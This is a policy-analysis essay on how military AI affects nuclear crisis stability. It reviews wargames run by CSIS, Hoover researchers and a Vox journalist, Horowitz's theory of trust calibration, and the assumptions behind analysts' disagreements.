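CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from early 2023. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose small ally, Orange, had a dispute at sea with Purple, another nuclear power. Both powers had a second-strike capability. The players didn't know that the researchers had written all of Purple's moves in advance and that Purple would escalate whatever Green did.

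The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government. The other group knew that Purple had military AI but not what it did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which included diplomatic, economic and military options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back again.

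The groups behaved alike on most measures. They combined diplomacy and pressure in similar ways and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed in the third round, when the group that knew little about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. Some of its members argued for escalating to de-escalate. The better-informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

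There was a weaker sign of the same pattern in the first round. The better-informed group chose ten of the mildest options, while the less-informed group chose only four. About 60 percent of the less-informed group's choices were of middling strength, compared with 36 percent of the better-informed group's. CSIS interprets these choices as probing, or pushing an opponent to find out what it can do.

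These results are better evidence about secrecy than about speed. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment can't show whether the same crisis would have gone better without AI. The researchers also didn't vary how long the players had to decide.

The sample was also small, with 14 or 15 people in each group, so the study could easily miss a real effect. If ignorance of Purple's AI doubled the share of players who favored a risky option, from 30 to 60 percent, a standard test would miss that difference more than half the time. The researchers made at least six comparisons. Even if the briefing made no difference, six comparisons would have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. A study of 29 players is too small to establish CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

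The discussions may be more informative than the statistics. Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the area, although they realized that Purple's software might mistake this for preparation to attack. Phua warned about this spiral of precautions, and experienced officials accepted the risk because they wanted the information.

Some players in the better-informed group also proposed slowing the crisis by attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, so that people would have more time to respond. But CSIS warns that blinding a rival might set off a system like Perimeter. Other players worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its software would keep giving advice based on old data.

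### Schneider's games at Hoover

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a much larger sample of 580 players. Its game was about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, not AI, but it tested a fear that also matters for AI. Some teams learned that an enemy might be able to disable their nuclear command, and some had a cyberweapon of this kind themselves. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that former heads of state, foreign ministers, senior NATO officers and others have played what appears to be the same game 115 times.

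Teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though they were somewhat more inclined to pre-delegate launch authority or experiment with automatic retaliation. Teams with a cyberweapon were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

This is some of the best evidence from games on whether military AI removes the chance to recover from early losses, since a state that loses its nuclear command may be unable to retaliate. It suggests that fear of such a loss leads states to change their launch rules more readily than to strike first, and that analysts should worry at least as much about a state that trusts its new technology as about a state that fears that technology. However, players may behave differently with AI, and they faced no real losses in these games.

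Schneider's more recent games include AI weapons. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, including Schneider, had 107 national security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China. The researchers varied how accurate an AI weapon system was and how much training its crew had.

Keating, a journalist at Vox, played a similar game in the fall of 2025 with congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington. His team played advisers to President Xi Jinping during a standoff over Taiwan. A Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defenses of every ship in the region and respond to an attack faster than any person. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been in combat. At that rate, it would misclassify an average of two out of every 40 ships and aircraft.

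The team switched it on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US ship, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction seems to have been part of the script, so the game can show how officials react to an AI accident but not how likely one is.

All the groups in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. At least for Washington staffers, this supports Horowitz's point that leaders dislike giving up control. The AI hub could give ships under attack a few more seconds, while the president's advisers had time for a long discussion about whether to use it.

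### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz's 2019 argument was mostly about speed. In 2026, he also considered how much people trust the technology and how that trust changes. He thinks the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, at different times.

People often expect too much of a new technology at first. If a military fields it at this stage, automation bias is likely, and leaders may take more risks in a crisis because they overrate their own surveillance. Horowitz thinks AI is most dangerous to strategic stability during this period.

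Then the technology improves, but accidents and disappointment have made people wary, so they trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In a recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone, even when both had the same capabilities. In a nuclear crisis, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

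With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz calls this calibration and thinks training can speed it up. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. Horowitz also thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, as protection against automation bias.

The effect of better AI therefore depends on timing. Horowitz sees the greatest risk when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems. Very slow progress would be safer because militaries would not deploy the system, and very fast progress might be too, because the problems would soon disappear.

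The framework is plausible for software like Maven, which thousands of people use every day and can compare with what they later find on the ground. It is less convincing for nuclear warning, where officers can learn how often a program raises false alarms but not how often it would miss a real attack, because there are no real attacks to check it against. Calibration may therefore remain incomplete for the system whose mistakes would do the most harm. Frequent updates make this worse, since officers may learn little about the next version from ten years' experience with the current one.

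### States that doubt their own forces

Horowitz's main prediction is that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Suppose an automatic launch system has a 1 percent chance each year of firing by mistake, and that it raises the chance of retaliating after a decapitation strike from 95 to 99 percent in a secure state and from 30 to 90 percent in an insecure one. Both states run the same risk of an accidental nuclear war, but the secure state has less reason to accept it because it gains 4 percentage points rather than 60.

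The United States fits the prediction. In 2016, when the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, then head of its nuclear forces, said he wanted the plane to carry a crew, especially on nuclear missions. Russia fits less well, because it announced Poseidon and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, even though it has a huge arsenal with submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are inferior, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

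That may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test. If a state is judged insecure because it automated, no case could contradict the theory. A fair test would first measure a state's confidence, for example from its patrol patterns and internal debates, and then look at what it had automated.

Iran offers a partial test, although it has no nuclear weapons. After losing its senior commanders in June 2025, it reportedly gave provincial missile commanders authority to fire. It loosened its launch rules, as Horowitz would expect of an insecure state, but delegated to people rather than software. Because Iran was an autocracy, its trust in those officers is some evidence against the idea that autocrats will prefer machines.

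An insecure state might also use AI in a way that makes a crisis safer. Horowitz points out that uncrewed submarines or bombers could stay at sea or in the air for months, which might give a country with few nuclear platforms a more reliable second strike. Its leaders would then have less reason to hurry, but they would have to accept nuclear weapons with nobody on board to notice a mistake.

Lin (2025), in a commonsense guide to AI and nuclear weapons, similarly argues that the risks of AI in nuclear command depend on a state's doctrine, forces and communications. One of Lin's tests for a lower-risk use is whether it allows time for human review. By that test, the same warning software is safer in a country that plans to absorb an attack than in one that plans to launch on warning.

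### What the analysts assume

Much of the disagreement comes from four assumptions, and the first is how good the sensors will be. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, says he thinks AI can now help track targets that used to survive by moving, including aircraft carriers, submarines, missiles and groups of leaders. He expects the next 15 years to be inherently more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so, and attributes this to new technology, the return of nuclear weapons to great-power competition, and shifts in economic power.

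Bracken compares this with the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. An app can record a driver's speed, location and number of left turns, from which the insurer can work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Software could similarly combine many small traces of a missile crew's routine. But unlike a driver who has agreed to carry the app, a missile crew can leave its phones behind and change its routine on purpose.

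Horowitz doubts that an attacker could track and destroy every hidden launcher at once, and RAND is also skeptical in its 2026 report on hiding and finding. Bracken himself notes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or counter it. This should limit how long any state stays exposed, although a war could start before that state catches up.

Analysts also differ on whether militaries will adopt AI cautiously. Horowitz surveys studies of military AI and nuclear escalation, including a June 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He thinks arguments in this literature generally make strong negative assumptions about how states will behave under uncertainty. Some depend on militaries automating early warning before the automation works.

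*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) offers some support for expecting caution. In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they found that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which gave priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattacks. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress toward human control, mainly China's agreement with the United States in November 2024.

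However, giving nuclear systems a low priority isn't quite the same as being cautious about them. The Pentagon could return to them in a few years overconfident, because AI had done well in conventional campaigns against much weaker enemies.

A third assumption is that nuclear states will still be able to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI's most important effect on global security depends on whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. If nuclear states can still strike back, even a country with far better AI can't dominate them completely. On this view, faster conventional war is dangerous, but the threat of nuclear retaliation limits it.

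Pruet and colleagues consider what happens if that limit looks uncertain. In their example, one country leads in AI and the other is permanently behind. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country is better off waiting, because an attack would harm it more than falling behind. If the benefits will arrive suddenly and be decisive, it has a reason to attack the leader's AI program first. It may have months to think about this, but the belief that it could never catch up pushes it to act.

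The last assumption concerns the kind of war. James Acton thinks the danger may come from a conventional war. An analyst who thinks only about nuclear systems could miss this and be reassured that those systems are old, slow and under human control. Acton told Keating that if the United States used AI so much better than China that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Horowitz's reply that such a defeat need not weaken nuclear deterrence doesn't address this danger, because a government might use nuclear weapons to avoid losing Taiwan even if it was sure its own missiles would survive.

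### Warnings from insiders

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI based part of their February 2026 paper on interviews with senior officials and other experts. The experts warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions, make going to war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal, but none was confident of predicting what would happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought the effect would depend mainly on how well militaries absorb the technology.

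These warnings deserve some weight because many of the 18 people thanked in the paper for speaking with OpenAI have run large parts of the US national security system. But the warnings are not an independent check on the other work. The group, which is nearly all American, includes Horowitz as well as the head of RAND and OpenAI's own chief economist.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest because it sells the technology. That is a reason to somewhat discount the paper's suggestions that computing power could become essential to national power and that governments need to collaborate more closely with AI companies. The warning about decision time is less obviously good for business, and the paper still lists how far AI will shorten decision time as an open question.

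### Why recovery gets less attention

Most of this work covers decision time more than recovery. The CSIS game ended soon after Green had lost 10 percent of its air and naval forces, so players never had to repair runways or replace generals. RAND's main findings are about speed, signals and commitment. In Keating's game, the crisis stopped just short of war. Horowitz and the OpenAI paper discuss survival mostly in terms of whether nuclear forces could strike back, which covers only the first hours of recovery.

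Analysts test time pressure more than recovery, probably in part because it is easier to simulate. Researchers can put officials under time pressure in an afternoon by giving them ten minutes instead of an hour. To study recovery, they would need to represent weeks of repairs, ammunition deliveries and new appointments, and much of the data would be secret. Nuclear strategists also tend to treat the first exchange as decisive, which makes sense for an all-out nuclear war but not for a campaign like the one against Iran.

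A fairly simple game could separate the two claims. Researchers could give all the players the same warning of an attack, allow half of them ten minutes to respond and the other half three hours, and tell half of each group that most of their forces would survive. If the players with ten minutes and secure forces waited, while those with three hours and vulnerable forces struck first, fear of permanent loss would matter more than time pressure. The reverse result would point to time pressure. None of the three sets of games varied both the time to respond and the security of the forces.
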